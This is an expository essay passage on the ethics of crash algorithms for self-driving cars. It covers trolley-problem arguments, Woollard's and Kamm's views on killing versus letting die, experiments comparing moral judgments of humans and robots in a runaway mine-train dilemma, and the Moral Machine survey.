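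In the tunnel case, if swerving is certain to kill the passenger and carrying on is certain to kill the child, the argument favours neither choice, because someone equally likely to be either person has a 50 per cent risk of dying under either rule. If an airbag gave the passenger an 80 per cent chance of surviving the crash into the wall, the same person would face a 10 per cent risk from swerving and a 50 per cent risk from carrying on, and should prefer swerving.

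A more serious problem is that the same calculation also supports pushing the man off the footbridge. If six people are placed at random, five on the track and one on the bridge, a rule of pushing cuts each person's risk of death from 5/6 to 1/6. *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases* describes a smaller version. Three people are inside suitcases, one above a track and two on it, and nobody knows who is where. Pushing the upper suitcase off saves the two below and reduces each person's risk from 2/3 to 1/3. Everyone has reason to vote for the push, even though it kills someone. Deontologists disagree about whether to push, and the article draws on a paper in which Kowalczyk argues that both answers lead to serious difficulties.

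If the suitcases are transparent, the person on top no longer has any reason to vote for the push, although the push would have the same result. Those who allow the push only when the suitcases are opaque must explain why knowing who is on top matters so much. The equivalent question for cars is whether to judge the rule when the engineers write it or when the car applies it. The engineers don't know who will be at the side of the road, but by the time of the crash, the car's cameras have located a particular person there, and the rule directs the car at that person.

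The ex ante argument also applies to human drivers. Driving schools could teach everyone to steer towards the smaller group, and learners don't know whom they will meet either. The main practical difference is that software will follow the rule and a frightened driver probably won't. The argument supports a different rule for machines only if people's exposure to the risk is equal enough for nobody to lose by the rule, and if their interest in the rule beforehand can outweigh a prohibition on killing.

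Real roads also create expectations that random places leave out. Thomson's mayor could not send a trolley onto the siding because he had promised the picnickers that none would come. A kerb gives pedestrians a similar, unspoken assurance. This might explain how someone could approve of turning a trolley from one track to another but object to a car swerving onto the pavement. The assurance would count equally against a human driver who swerved there.

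### Whose life the car may favour

A driver who carries on into the tunnel may say that nobody has to die for a stranger. Most moral views allow people to give some extra weight to their own lives. Software has no life of its own, so it seems a machine must be impartial where a human need not be.

The driver's permission is narrower than this suggests. In *The New Trolley Problem*, the philosopher Fiona Woollard compares two cases in which a snake has bitten Bob, who will die unless he reaches hospital quickly. In the first, a boulder blocks the road, and Bob can get past only by pushing it down a slope, where it will crush Victor, who is trapped. In the second, the boulder is already rolling towards Victor, and Bob could stop it by parking his car in its path, but he would then reach hospital too late. Most people think that Bob may drive on in the second case but may not push the boulder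 in the first. Bob is not entitled to kill Victor, even to save his own life.

Driving over the child looks more like pushing the boulder than like driving past it. Antti Kauppinen, as Woollard reports, thinks that a neutral third party who could steer an ordinary car away from an innocent bystander would have to do so even if the driver would die, because the driver is responsible for creating the risk. He extends this to the users of self-driving cars and concludes that the cars should shift risk away from outsiders and onto users. Woollard agrees that responsibility for risk matters, but thinks it also matters that the driver would count as killing the bystander. In an Oxford talk, the bioethicist John Harris (2019) said that neither human nor machine drivers may automatically impose risk or death on innocent road users to avoid even the slightest risk to themselves. If Harris and Kauppinen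 are right, the driver has no permission to kill the child that the machine could inherit.

Even people who believe that one may do anything necessary to save one's own life need a further argument to apply this to a car. A chauffeur steering by remote control from an office would be in no danger himself, and his passenger's wish to survive would hardly entitle him to run over a child. A car company is in much the same position. In 2016, Christoph von Hugo of Mercedes said that the company's self-driving cars would put the people inside first, since theirs were the lives the car could be surest of saving. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, recounts the outcry that followed and von Hugo's retreat. Certainty about whom one can save is a respectable reason, but it differs from self-preservation and would favour the pedestrian whenever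 the pedestrian was easier to save.

Millar proposed passing the permission on to the passenger, who could choose in advance, at least where the choice is important enough to justify asking. A very old passenger, for example, might always choose the wall to save a child. He compared the tunnel case to a decision at the end of life. Doctors do not impose chemotherapy or resuscitation on patients who refuse it, and he thought that engineers who choose the outcome for everyone are guilty of a similar paternalism. Nyholm (2018), in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, treats this as one side of a wider debate about whether everyone should have the same "ethics settings". The medical comparison supports only half of Millar's conclusion. A patient who refuses treatment risks their own life, so by analogy a passenger may choose the wall. But a passenger who chooses to go straight on decides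 that the child will die, and hospitals do not let patients make that kind of choice for somebody else.

Human and machine differ most clearly when nobody is in the car, as in San Francisco and Santa Monica. An empty car in the tunnel case should obviously hit the wall. Geoff Keeling's motorcycle case is harder. A motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A self-driving car can brake, in which case the crowd will die, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing him and protecting the crowd. Keeling thought it too demanding to require the car to intervene. Woollard asks who would bear the demand if the car were empty. It might fall on the engineers or the owner, if the law could punish them for the death or if the manoeuvre were very hard to program. But if everyone agreed that intervening was permissible, the law protected those responsible, and the engineering was straightforward,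 it would not be too demanding to allow cars on the road only if they minimise deaths in this way. Woollard leaves open whether killing the motorcyclist is permissible.

The argument starts from what it means for something to belong to someone. My body is mine only if other people may not damage it as they please and I don't have to let them use it whenever they need it more. The first protection explains why we may not do harm, and the second explains why we may allow it. Similarly, a laptop would not really belong to someone who had to lend it to every stranger with an urgent essay. A car doesn't own its bodywork in this sense, so it doesn't need the second protection. Christian List, whom Woollard cites, thinks machines could have rights, as universities do, but only if this served the interests of beings that matter for their own sake.

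The case changes again if the car has a passenger. Suppose the car could save the crowd by blocking the motorcycle, at some risk to her. It seems too much to ask her to sacrifice herself, but she isn't being asked to do anything, since the car moves with her inside it. Woollard concludes that her permission to allow harm turns into a protection against others harming her by using something that contains her. A variant of the footbridge case illustrates this: the man on the bridge is light, but he is inside a heavy metal sphere that will stop the trolley. Pushing the sphere uses it to stop the trolley and takes him with it.

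The passenger therefore keeps a claim against the people who program her car, but that claim does not justify running over other people. Her claim is strong in the blocking case, where the danger comes from the motorcycle. In the tunnel, her own car is the danger, and the child also has a claim. The argument began with the driver's special concern for herself, but it is now about a conflict between two people, and the engineers must avoid killing either of them.

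### Whether a programmed car kills or lets die

Foot's driver kills someone whichever track he takes, while Thomson's bystander lets five people die if she leaves the switch alone. A teaching handout from the University of Colorado treats a self-driving car like the driver, because the car is arguably about to do harm whatever happens. On that reading, swerving does less harm than staying on course, and the distinction between doing and allowing harm gives no reason not to swerve.

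Whether a car resembles the driver or a bystander matters a great deal on Thomson's 2008 view, which requires the driver to turn towards the one but forbids most bystanders to do so. In *Who Turned the Trolley?*, a lecture on whether the distinction between killing and letting die can dissolve the trolley problem, Frances Kamm (2024) examines that view and tries to defend a position Thomson once held. If a bystander may turn the trolley, as Thomson originally thought, the classification matters less, because the car may swerve in either case, though it must do so if it resembles the driver.

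The philosophers Talbot, Jenkins and Purves, whom Woollard discusses at length, place autonomous machines closer to natural disasters than to human agents. When lightning strikes us, nobody violates our rights. They argue that agents act for reasons, which requires beliefs or desires, which in turn require consciousness, and that machines currently lack consciousness. If they are right, nothing a car does can be wrong in itself, only better or worse in its results, and the best world would be one in which machines behaved like perfect consequentialists. This is the purest form of the separate-rules view. On this view, prohibitions bind a human driver, but when software is driving, only the number of deaths matters. List disputes the premise, because he thinks self-driving cars can have beliefs and desires, much as companies can, and that engineers could in principle make them morally responsible.

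Woollard's reply does not depend on settling that dispute, because people can do harm through objects that are not agents. If a car skids towards a pedestrian and the driver freezes, we say that she ran him over, even though she did nothing with her body. We treat the car as an extension of her. In a related example from Warren Quinn, a train is carrying someone to rescue five people, and a man is on the line. The rescuer could stop the train but lets it run. Quinn thought this counts as doing harm because the rescuer controls the train and intends it to go on. Woollard finds this explanation unsatisfactory because the frozen driver intends nothing. Also, someone who could easily block a log rolling towards his enemy, but lets it roll because he wants the man hurt, intends the harm but only allows it.

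Woollard's *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?* adapts a case from Kamm. A self-driving car is taking a badly injured passenger to hospital down a narrow road, and a pedestrian is trapped in front of it. If the car stops, the passenger will die of the injuries, and if it goes on, it will crush the pedestrian. One person dies either way, so a rule of minimising deaths does not favour either choice, but almost everyone thinks the car must stop, just as a tram driver would have to. The easiest explanation is that going on would be doing harm, and that the pedestrian is protected against this no matter who or what is driving. But no one has quite the same relation to a self-driving car as a driver has to an ordinary one, so it is unclear who, if anyone, counts as doing what the car does. Woollard thinks existing ideas may not settle this and people may have to adopt a convention. They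 could attribute the car's behaviour to its maker or its user, or treat the car as an agent for this purpose. Woollard rules out only having no prohibition at all.

This example is persuasive, and it fits theories that base the prohibition on the victim. According to a review of Kamm's *Intricate Ethics* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, her case for restrictions on harming centres on the person who would be harmed rather than on the agent. Replacing the driver with software changes nothing about that person. Theories that base the prohibition on the agent, for instance on what it takes to see oneself as responsible for one's own acts, have more trouble explaining why it should apply to a machine. Whether the distinction between doing and allowing harm applies to machines therefore depends partly on an older disagreement about why it matters for humans.

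One part of the distinction between doing and allowing harm seems not to apply to a car's designers. A driver who keeps her hands still can sometimes say that she did nothing, but an engineer who writes "stay in lane" has done as much as one who writes "swerve", because the car needs an instruction in either case. Woollard uses this to show that requiring a car to intervene does not require its programmers to do more. The two instructions may still differ morally, because one may result in the car killing a person while the other results in the car failing to save somebody from a danger it did not create.

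### What the designers may build

The best case for the same-rules view starts from the fact that engineers are human agents, whatever cars may be. If people may not kill someone with their own hands, they may not do it with a device, and a delay between setting the device and the death makes no difference. A householder who rigs a gun to fire at anyone who opens the door has killed the burglar it shoots, even if the householder was abroad that night. Talbot, Jenkins and Purves accept this point, although they deny that machines are agents. They find it hard to see how designing and deploying a machine that will kill a woman called Agatha could be less wrong than killing her directly. They therefore don't conclude that engineers may always build consequentialist machines just because those machines would have the best results.

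Kamm imagined a machine of this sort in 1996. As Nyholm recounts, somebody has to program a self-driving ambulance either to always prioritise reaching the hospital quickly, even if it runs into pedestrians, or never to do so. The ex ante argument can make the first program look attractive. Suppose it would save ten patients a year and kill two pedestrians, and that everyone in the town is equally likely to be a patient or a pedestrian. They would all be safer with it. But when the time came, the ambulance would run over someone it could have stopped for. Anyone who thinks a human ambulance driver must brake has to hold either that the town cannot authorise in advance what its driver may not do, or that agreeing beforehand changes what is right at the time. The same-rules view depends on the first position, and the hospital case gives that position considerable support.

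Writing ordinary crash software is not much like planning to kill Agatha, though, because the programmers want nobody to die, cannot name a victim and may never see the rule used. Everyone who sells cars knows that some of them will kill people, and a ban on doing anything that might be fatal would end driving. Anyone who holds the same-rules view must therefore say how much risk is acceptable, and trolley cases don't show how much. Talbot, Jenkins and Purves argue that, under some kinds of uncertainty, it is permissible to build a consequentialist robot even if deontology is true. Still, an instruction to swerve into the smaller group differs from the general danger of putting cars on the road, because it makes the car steer towards a person it has already detected.

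The five and the one may also differ in ways unrelated to their number. In a 2020 chapter on self-driving cars, which Nyholm summarises, Kamm pointed out that the people in her trolley cases are equally innocent, whereas real crashes often involve somebody who caused the danger. She and Kauppinen think that such a person may be more liable to bear the harm. In *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, Hübner and White draw on Foot and Thomson to distinguish people who are involved in a dangerous situation from people who are not, and they prefer this distinction to a rule that only minimises harm. If five people had run onto a motorway for a dare while one stood behind the barrier, many people would refuse to swerve into the one. These considerations apply to both drivers and machines, so they favour the same-rules view, although a car's software may be much worse than a person at recognising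 who is at fault.

Even if the argument from the designers' duties succeeds, it shows only that engineers may not build a car to do what a driver would be forbidden to do. They might not be allowed to build in everything a driver would be permitted to do, because some of those permissions exist to protect the driver's control over her own life and body. Woollard's empty car has no claim to such control, so engineers might have to make it intervene where a human could refuse.

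A defender of the same-rules view can answer that the rule has not changed. People are allowed to guard their bodies more closely than their property, and a woman who could save the child at the tunnel by wrecking her own parked car would be obliged to do so. This answer is plausible, but it makes the same-rules view a claim about underlying principles, so the software's instructions could still differ from the advice one would give a driver.

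## A runaway mine train with a human or a robot at the switch

Psychologists have been asking the public whether machines should follow the same rules as people. One series of experiments has used the same story for more than a decade. A repairman in a coal mine sees four miners on a train that has lost its brakes and steering. If the train stays on course, it will crash into a massive wall and kill all four. He can switch it onto a side rail, where it will slow down and the four will survive, but it will kill a miner working there in a headset. Other participants read the same story with "an advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" in the repairman's place.

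This is Thomson's switch case with four lives at stake instead of five. Because only the agent changes, any difference between the two groups' answers must come from the agent or from chance. Before participants learn what the agent does, they answer whether switching the train is permissible or whether the agent should do it. After reading that the agent switched the train or left it alone, they say whether this was morally wrong and use a slider to show how much blame the agent deserves.

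### The first results

Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015), in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, reported two online experiments with 316 participants in total. They concluded that people apply different moral norms to humans and robots. Participants more strongly expected the robot than the man to sacrifice one person to save several, and they blamed the robot more than the man for not doing so. In the second experiment, according to Scheutz and Malle's *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, 49 per cent of participants thought it wrong for the man to switch the train, and 15 per cent thought it wrong for him to leave it. For the robot, the figures were 13 per cent for switching the train and 30 per cent for leaving it.

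This looked like public support for the separate-rules view, since people seemed to want a machine to count lives but were wary of a man who did. But the evidence about permissibility was much weaker. In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021) reanalysed data from 127 people in the first experiment and found that 73.5 per cent thought the robot was permitted to switch the train, against 65.4 per cent for the man. The p-value was 0.36, well above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. If people judged the two alike, a gap at least this large would still appear in about a third of such samples. An experiment would need about 500 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting an eight-point gap.

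### What the robot looks like

*Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2016) added drawings to the story, since a reader told only about a "repair robot" could imagine almost anything. Each of the 633 participants saw a man, a robot with a human-like body, a mechanical-looking robot, or a stationary AI system that watched the mine through cameras. The text about the two robots was identical.

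The difference in judgments of wrongness had disappeared, but a difference in blame remained. On a blame scale from 0 to 100, participants gave the man 47.9 for switching the train and 27.8 for not switching it. They gave the mechanical robot 24.0 for switching and 31.4 for not switching. Like the man, the humanoid robot and the AI system received more blame for switching than for not switching. The gap between the man and the mechanical robot appeared when the text described switching the train "onto the side rail", but not when it described directing the train "toward the single miner".

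Malle and Scheutz tentatively concluded that a human-like appearance leads people to judge a robot as they would a person. But when they compared the two robots directly, the difference was not significant (p = 0.11). A second experiment with 941 people did not reproduce the result, and participants blamed every agent more for switching. In a third, with 423 people, the agent could save the four by opening a chute and dropping a heavy cart onto the track. The pattern reappeared, but with pictures it was again not significant (p = 0.08).

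Laakasuo, Palomäki and Köbis (2021), in *Moral Uncanny Valley*, also varied the robot's appearance. Their title refers to people's dislike of robots that look eerily human. According to Neuroscience News' *The Appearance of Robots Affects Our Perception of the Morality of Their Decisions*, participants judged a humanoid robot's decisions to be less ethical than the same decisions by a human or an ordinary-looking robot. In the mine experiments, people had judged the humanoid robot much as they judged the man. Appearance may well matter, but the studies found different effects.

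### Similar norms, different blame

Komatsu and colleagues distinguished two kinds of moral judgment that the first paper had treated as parts of one pattern. A norm judgment is about what an agent may, must or must not do, and can be made before anything happens. A blame judgment usually comes afterwards and depends on more, including whether the agent acted intentionally, could have prevented the harm and had good reasons. Suppose two people miss a friend's funeral, one because her train broke down and the other because he stayed in bed. The same norm applied to both, but we blame only the one who stayed in bed.

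The researchers tested both kinds of judgment in Japan, using the original switch story with 503 participants. They then ran the chute version in Japan and the United States at the same time, with 712 Japanese and 422 American participants left after excluding people who rejected the idea of morally judging a robot. The Americans judged the two agents almost alike, with 54.8 per cent saying the robot was permitted to open the chute and 56.8 per cent saying the man was. In Japan, 50.6 per cent said the robot was permitted to open it and 39.7 per cent said the man was. Komatsu and colleagues also mentioned other American replications of the 2015 experiment, unpublished at the time, in which norms for humans and robots were "indistinguishable".

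The table shows the blame ratings from several of these experiments. "Acts" means switching the train or opening the chute.

| Experiment | Man acts | Man does nothing | Robot acts | Robot does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malle and colleagues 2015, second experiment | 60 | 12 | 40 | 29 |
| Malle and Scheutz 2016, switch, mechanical robot | 47.9 | 27.8 | 24.0 | 31.4 |
| Malle and Scheutz 2016, chute, mechanical robot | 49.9 | 32.2 | 33.6 | 38.7 |
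| Komatsu and colleagues 2021, switch, Japan | 38.3 | 22.0 | 36.3 | 30.4 |
| Komatsu and colleagues 2021, chute, both countries | 41.2 | 14.3 | 42.4 | 23.7 |

In every row, people blamed the robot more than the man for doing nothing, but in three of the five rows they blamed the robot more for acting than for doing nothing. In the earlier experiments, they also blamed the robot less than the man for acting, but this difference had almost disappeared in the 2021 experiments.

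Malle and colleagues returned to the question in *People's judgments of humans and robots in a classic moral dilemma* (*Cognition*, 2025). Bonnefon, in *Editorial to the Special Issue on Morality and AI*, presents the paper as an example of how thoroughly researchers need to study such judgments. Chen and Xie (2026) report in *The Alignment Target Problem* that it covers thirteen studies and finds that people hold humans and robots to similar norms in trolley-style dilemmas, but blame humans less than robots for choosing to do nothing.

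The conclusion changed because much of the original evidence for different norms did not hold up. The gap in permissibility was never statistically secure, and it didn't reappear among Americans in the chute experiment or the replications. The gap in wrongness was large, but none of the three experiments in 2016 clearly reproduced it. Scheutz and Malle suggested that it might have arisen because the story in the second 2015 experiment was slightly ambiguous. Some participants may have thought that the man was using the miner's body to stop the train, but that the robot was killing the miner only as a side effect. If so, they were applying the same norm to acts they understood differently.

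It is less certain why people are more lenient towards the man. Komatsu and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to imagine themselves at the switch and see reasons for his decision than to do the same for a robot. This resembles the distinction between breaking a rule and having an excuse for it, because even people who think the man should have acted have some understanding for him if he cannot bring himself to kill someone. Malle, Magar and Scheutz (2017) earlier made a similar comparison for a military drone strike.

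One result seems to support this explanation. Participants who had said that opening the chute was permissible, and then read that the agent had left it closed, blamed the robot almost 17 points more than the man, in both Japan and the United States. Komatsu and colleagues assumed that these participants saw doing nothing as a violation of a norm, but an act can be permissible without being required. Some participants may have thought that the man was free to choose and that the robot had a duty to act, which would mean they applied different norms to the two.

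The Japanese results also limit the claim that norms are the same. Komatsu and colleagues had predicted the difference there. They reasoned that sacrificing another person is less acceptable in Japan because people there tend to keep the same social relationships for life, and that this would not apply to a robot. The results of the chute experiment matched this prediction. In the switch experiment, Japanese participants were also more permissive towards the robot, by about ten points, but this gap was statistically indistinguishable from the eight-point gap in the original American data.

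### When people know who programmed the robot

In all these experiments, some participants refused to blame the robot because they thought it had no moral capacities or was only following its programmers. In the chute experiment, a quarter of the Americans and about a fifth of the Japanese did not think the robot was a suitable target of moral judgment. If programmers are responsible for what the robot does, it makes sense to ask what they should program it to do.

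Chen and Xie put this question to 1,002 American adults in August 2025, using the original mine story. Each participant read one of four versions. One had a repairman at the switch, and the other three had a robot. Two of the robot versions added that the company's engineers had programmed it. Participants judged the engineers' choice in one of those two, and the act of whoever was at the switch in the other three versions.

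| Whom participants judged | Permissible to switch the train, or to program this | Should switch the train, or program this |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot, programmers not mentioned | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot described as programmed by engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers programming the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

The repairman and the unexplained robot received the same score for permissibility. More people said that the robot should switch the train than said the repairman should, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.143). The study could still have missed a real difference. With about 250 people in each group, the results are compatible with a true share anywhere from 2 percentage points higher for the repairman to 13 points higher for the robot.

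Mentioning the engineers had a larger effect. The share who thought it permissible for the robot to switch the train was about nine points lower than for the repairman (p = 0.027) or the unexplained robot (p = 0.029), and both differences were significant. The engineers' own score was about eight points lower than the repairman's or the unexplained robot's, which was borderline significant (p = 0.050 and 0.053).

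The programmed robot scored 10.4 points lower than the unexplained robot on what the agent should do (p = 0.008), and the engineers scored 13.4 points lower than the unexplained robot (p = 0.001). Neither differed significantly from the repairman, although the difference for the engineers was close to significant (p = 0.058).

The clearest finding is that people judge a robot differently when they are reminded that someone programmed it. They may also hold engineers to a stricter standard than a man at the switch, but the evidence is weaker. Chen and Xie describe participants as markedly more deontological when human design is visible. Still, more than 60 per cent supported the sacrificial choice on both questions in every version, and the engineers' involvement changed the answer of roughly one person in ten.

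Chen and Xie offer two explanations. People may accept a sacrifice in a single emergency but dislike making it a rule for every future case. Or they may object to letting a machine make this kind of decision, whatever it is programmed to do. Both could be true, since someone might object to a machine deciding because it would follow a fixed rule.

A large language model sorted all 1,002 of the participants' written explanations by theme. Participants complained that robots lack moral agency in 7.6 per cent of answers about the unexplained robot and 12.4 per cent of those about the programmed one, but in only 5.6 per cent of those about the engineers. An objection to delegating the decision may therefore explain the programmed robot's lower scores better than it explains the engineers' lower scores. Participants mentioned the difference between killing and letting die in 14.2 per cent of answers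 about the repairman and 12.0 per cent of those about the engineers, but in 7.2 per cent for each version of the robot. This difference seems to matter more to people when they are judging a human. Chen and Xie treat this part of their analysis as exploratory.

A further experiment could separate the two explanations. Suppose the company's handbook required human repairmen always to switch a runaway train towards the smaller group. If people dislike standing rules, they should object to this rule about as much as to the program, but if they dislike delegating to machines, they should object to the rule less than to the program.

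The ex ante argument makes the sacrificial choice easier to defend as a rule chosen in advance, but the participants' responses leaned slightly in the opposite direction. They might not have imagined that they could be any of the five miners, since nothing in the story prompted them to. They may also have known that miners who work alone on side rails would do badly under such a rule.

Eighty-nine participants said both that the train should go onto the side rail and that sending it there was impermissible. These answers contradict each other in ordinary moral logic, where whatever one ought to do must be permissible, and they raise doubts about what the questions measured. Chen and Xie suggest that in a tragic dilemma the duty to save lives may override the prohibition on killing without removing it, so that the best available act is still wrong. Some philosophers have defended that view.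 Some participants may also have used "impermissible" to mean that an act is terrible or breaks a rule.

### Dilemmas in which people expect different things of machines

Most people favour switching the mine train whether a human or a robot is at the switch, which leaves little room for a difference between the two. Chen and Xie report that Kneer and Viehoff made this point in 2025. Differences may be easier to find in dilemmas where people are more divided, or where the choice is not simply between killing one person and letting several die.

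In one such dilemma, a miner's body is the means of rescue. According to Chen and Xie, Chu and Liu found in 2023 that more participants thought a robot should sacrifice someone this way than thought a human should. This would mean that people exempt robots, at least partly, from the prohibition on using a person as a means. That is hard to reconcile with the view that the prohibition protects the victim, because the miner is used in the same way whether a human or a robot does it.

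The evidence conflicts, though. Scheutz and Malle had earlier tested a version in which hitting the single miner slows the train, much as in Thomson's loop. Thirty-six per cent of their 199 participants thought it wrong to direct the train at him, and 16 per cent thought it wrong not to. Whether the agent was a man or a robot made no difference to these judgments or to the blame ratings. Both results might be right, because these participants judged a decision the agent had already taken, whereas Chu and Liu asked what the agent should do. The earlier experiment was also small, with only about 50 people for each combination of agent and decision.

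In *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, Yuyan Zhang and colleagues reviewed the conflicting findings and added another. According to PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents*, participants judged an AI's action in the trolley case less permissible and more blameworthy than a human's, but no more wrong. Their judgments of the AI and the human did not differ in the footbridge case, where rescue requires using the victim. This is nearly the reverse of what one would expect from the 2015 mine experiments and Chu and Liu's result together.

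Allocating scarce resources can pose a different dilemma, between treating people fairly and doing the most good overall. For example, giving every patient an equal chance of treatment may save fewer lives than treating those most likely to recover. Chen and Xie report Kneer and Viehoff's finding that people more often want fairness put ahead of the greatest total welfare when an AI decides than when a human does. The public therefore does not always expect machines to be utilitarian.

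Sundvall and colleagues found something similar in *Innocence over utilitarianism*, which reports eight experiments with 3,752 participants. In their dilemma, a rescuer had to save either one innocent victim of an accident or the two people who had caused it. Participants judged a robot more favourably when it saved the innocent person than when it saved the two. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* describes a version at sea, in which two drunk people have caused the emergency. People judged a human lifeguard no more harshly for one choice than for the other, but they thought it bad if a robot saved the drunk pair.

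In the mine, the one and the four are equally innocent, so the stories could not be used to test whether innocence matters. The rescue experiments suggest that it does, at least for robots. Kamm and Kauppinen also thought it matters who caused the danger, but they didn't restrict this to machines. The public's judgment would be difficult to build into a robot. A rescue robot can count two people in the water much more easily than it can tell which of them was drunk, and it would have to establish who caused the accident before either drowned.

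In both the rescue and mine experiments, people allow a human some freedom to choose or hesitate but expect a robot to get the answer right, though which answer they consider right depends on the case. This interpretation fits the blame results and the lifeguard case better than the idea that machines should always save the greatest number. However, it doesn't explain Zhang's findings, and researchers would need to test it directly.

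### Whether people want a machine to decide at all

In the mine experiments, the robot is already at the switch. Someone could think it should save the four and still prefer that nobody had put it there. In nine studies covering driving, law, medicine and war, Bigman and Gray found that people did not want machines to make moral decisions, partly because they saw machines as lacking a complete mind (*People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, 2018).

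Later work suggests that this aversion is more selective. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* points out that a general dislike of machines making decisions should apply equally to all their decisions, but it doesn't. In one set of experiments, people accepted a human's decision to medicate a patient by force but rejected the same decision by a machine. Yet they allowed both human and robot nurses to disobey an order that might violate the patient's autonomy. Perhaps people are most reluctant to let machines override someone's wishes. If so, the mine dilemma would be a poor test of that reluctance, because nobody asks the miners what they want.

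*Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) distinguishes agency, roughly the capacity to plan and act, from experience, the capacity to feel. People judged machines more like humans when they thought the machines had more agency, but not when they thought the machines had more experience. If this is right, better planning software could lead the public to judge machines by more human standards, even if nobody believed the machines could feel.

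*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) examines situations in which humans and autonomous machines act together. Participants blamed whoever had violated a norm, human or machine, and when they blamed one more, they blamed the other less. This seems to contradict the mine experiments, where robots get more blame than humans for doing nothing. But the mine story gives people much more reason to excuse a human, because it involves two conflicting duties and a decision that many people would find unbearable.

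Blame can also shift for reasons unrelated to what anyone could have done. Arnestad and colleagues (2024), in research that Bonnefon summarises, found that people strongly want human drivers to be able to take back control from a self-driving car. But after a crash, people blamed the car less if the driver had that option, even if the driver could not have used it in time. A manufacturer could therefore reduce the blame on its car by adding a steering wheel, even if using it could not have prevented the crash.

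### What people judge and what is right

Chen and Xie accept that surveys like these cannot establish which choice is morally right. Although 71 per cent of Americans think the repairman may switch the train, the other 29 per cent are not mistaken just because they are in the minority.

Philosophers cannot entirely dismiss participants' judgments about these dilemmas, because they rely on similar judgments themselves, as Thomson did with the footbridge case. But Thomson then changed one detail at a time to see whether a principle could explain the reactions, and she was willing to change her mind. A participant in an online experiment usually answers within a few minutes, without testing the answer in this way.

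Some of the answers also depend on things that shouldn't matter. In Scheutz and Malle's experiment, 14 per cent of participants who judged the man first thought it wrong for him to leave the train on its course, compared with 35 per cent of those who had just judged a robot that did the same. His decision was the same in both cases, so at least one of those figures is a poor guide to whether it was wrong. The effect of writing "toward the single miner" instead of "onto the side rail" raises the same problem, since both phrases describe the same movement of the switch.

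The experiments are more useful for finding considerations that designers may have missed, such as whether the people in danger caused it. They can also correct designers' assumptions about what everyone else thinks. Bonnefon describes a 2025 study in which Purcell and colleagues found that people who build AI tend to favor different moral values for machines than the general public does. The builders could still be right, but they would need to argue for their values rather than assume that the public shares them.

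Even a company that wanted to do what the public thinks best would have to decide which public judgments to follow. In the chute experiment by Komatsu and colleagues, 52 per cent of participants across the two countries thought the robot was permitted to open the chute and save the four miners. Yet participants blamed the robot more, on average, for opening the chute (42) than for doing nothing (24). A company seeking the least blame would therefore build a robot that leaves the chute closed and lets the four die.

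## The Moral Machine survey

A car company has to sell its machine to the person the machine might sacrifice, unlike the mine robot, which has no passengers and which nobody has to buy. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) studied this problem in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (published in *Science* in 2016), using six online surveys of 1,928 Americans in total. Their work led to the Moral Machine, a website that collected about 40 million answers to crash dilemmas from around the world.

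### Cars that people approve of but would not buy

In the first of the six surveys, 76 per cent of 182 participants thought it more moral for a self-driving car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Asked how to program such cars, on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise deaths), they gave a median answer of 85. Approval depended heavily on how many pedestrians would be saved, and only 23 per cent of participants in the second survey approved of killing the passenger to save one. In the third, participants imagined a relative in the car with them, and on average they still rated the sacrifice slightly above the midpoint of the morality scale.

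Participants were much less keen to own the car. On a 100-point scale, their median likelihood of buying a car that always protected its passengers was 50. For a car that would sacrifice the participant and a relative to save more people, it was 19. In the fourth survey, participants divided 100 points among several algorithms. The one that would kill the car's passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a program for other people's cars, but only 33 as a program for a car they might buy.

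Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because each person gains from a choice that leaves everyone worse off if all make it. Suppose that a million people walk and ride equally often, and that 100 crashes a year force a car to kill either its one passenger or ten pedestrians. If every car minimises deaths, 100 passengers die, and each person's yearly risk is 1 in 10,000. Someone who switches to a self-protective car escapes almost all of that risk, since other people's cars will still spare her when she is on foot. But if everybody switches, 1,000 pedestrians die, and each person's risk rises to 1 in 1,000. Even then, nobody can reduce her own risk by switching back. The ex ante argument explains why all these people could vote for the rule that saves the most lives, but none of them has a selfish reason to buy a car that follows it.

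Governments often solve such problems through regulation, such as requiring vaccinations for schoolchildren, but participants did not want that here. Even when they imagined only themselves dying to save ten pedestrians, their average support for regulation was below the midpoint of the scale. The median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without the regulation and 21 with it.

A compulsory rule of sacrifice could therefore lead to more deaths than it prevented. Suppose self-driving cars would prevent 20,000 deaths a year if everyone used them, and the rule would prevent 20 more. If the benefits were proportional to the number of users, the rule would do more harm than good if it put off more than about one buyer in a thousand.

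These answers are a weak guide to what customers would do, because the respondents were judging a product that nobody could yet buy and had just imagined their own deaths. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that attitudes might change. Someone who hires a robotaxi for ten minutes may never think about its crash settings.

### How the website built its dilemmas

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan then joined a larger team to create the Moral Machine, which opened in June 2016. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) reported 39.61 million decisions by more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Each dilemma showed two pictures of a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. In one, the car stayed on course and killed one group, and in the other it swerved and killed another. Visitors answered the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking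 on the outcome they preferred.

The website's software drew each group of one to five characters from a set of 20, which included a baby in a pushchair, doctors, executives, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. A session had 13 dilemmas. One was completely random, and the other 12 covered six attributes, with two dilemmas for each: species, number, age, gender, physical fitness and social status. In a gender dilemma, each female character in one group had a male counterpart in the other, such as a female athlete and a male athlete. In a number dilemma, the software started with two identical groups and added one to four characters to one of them.

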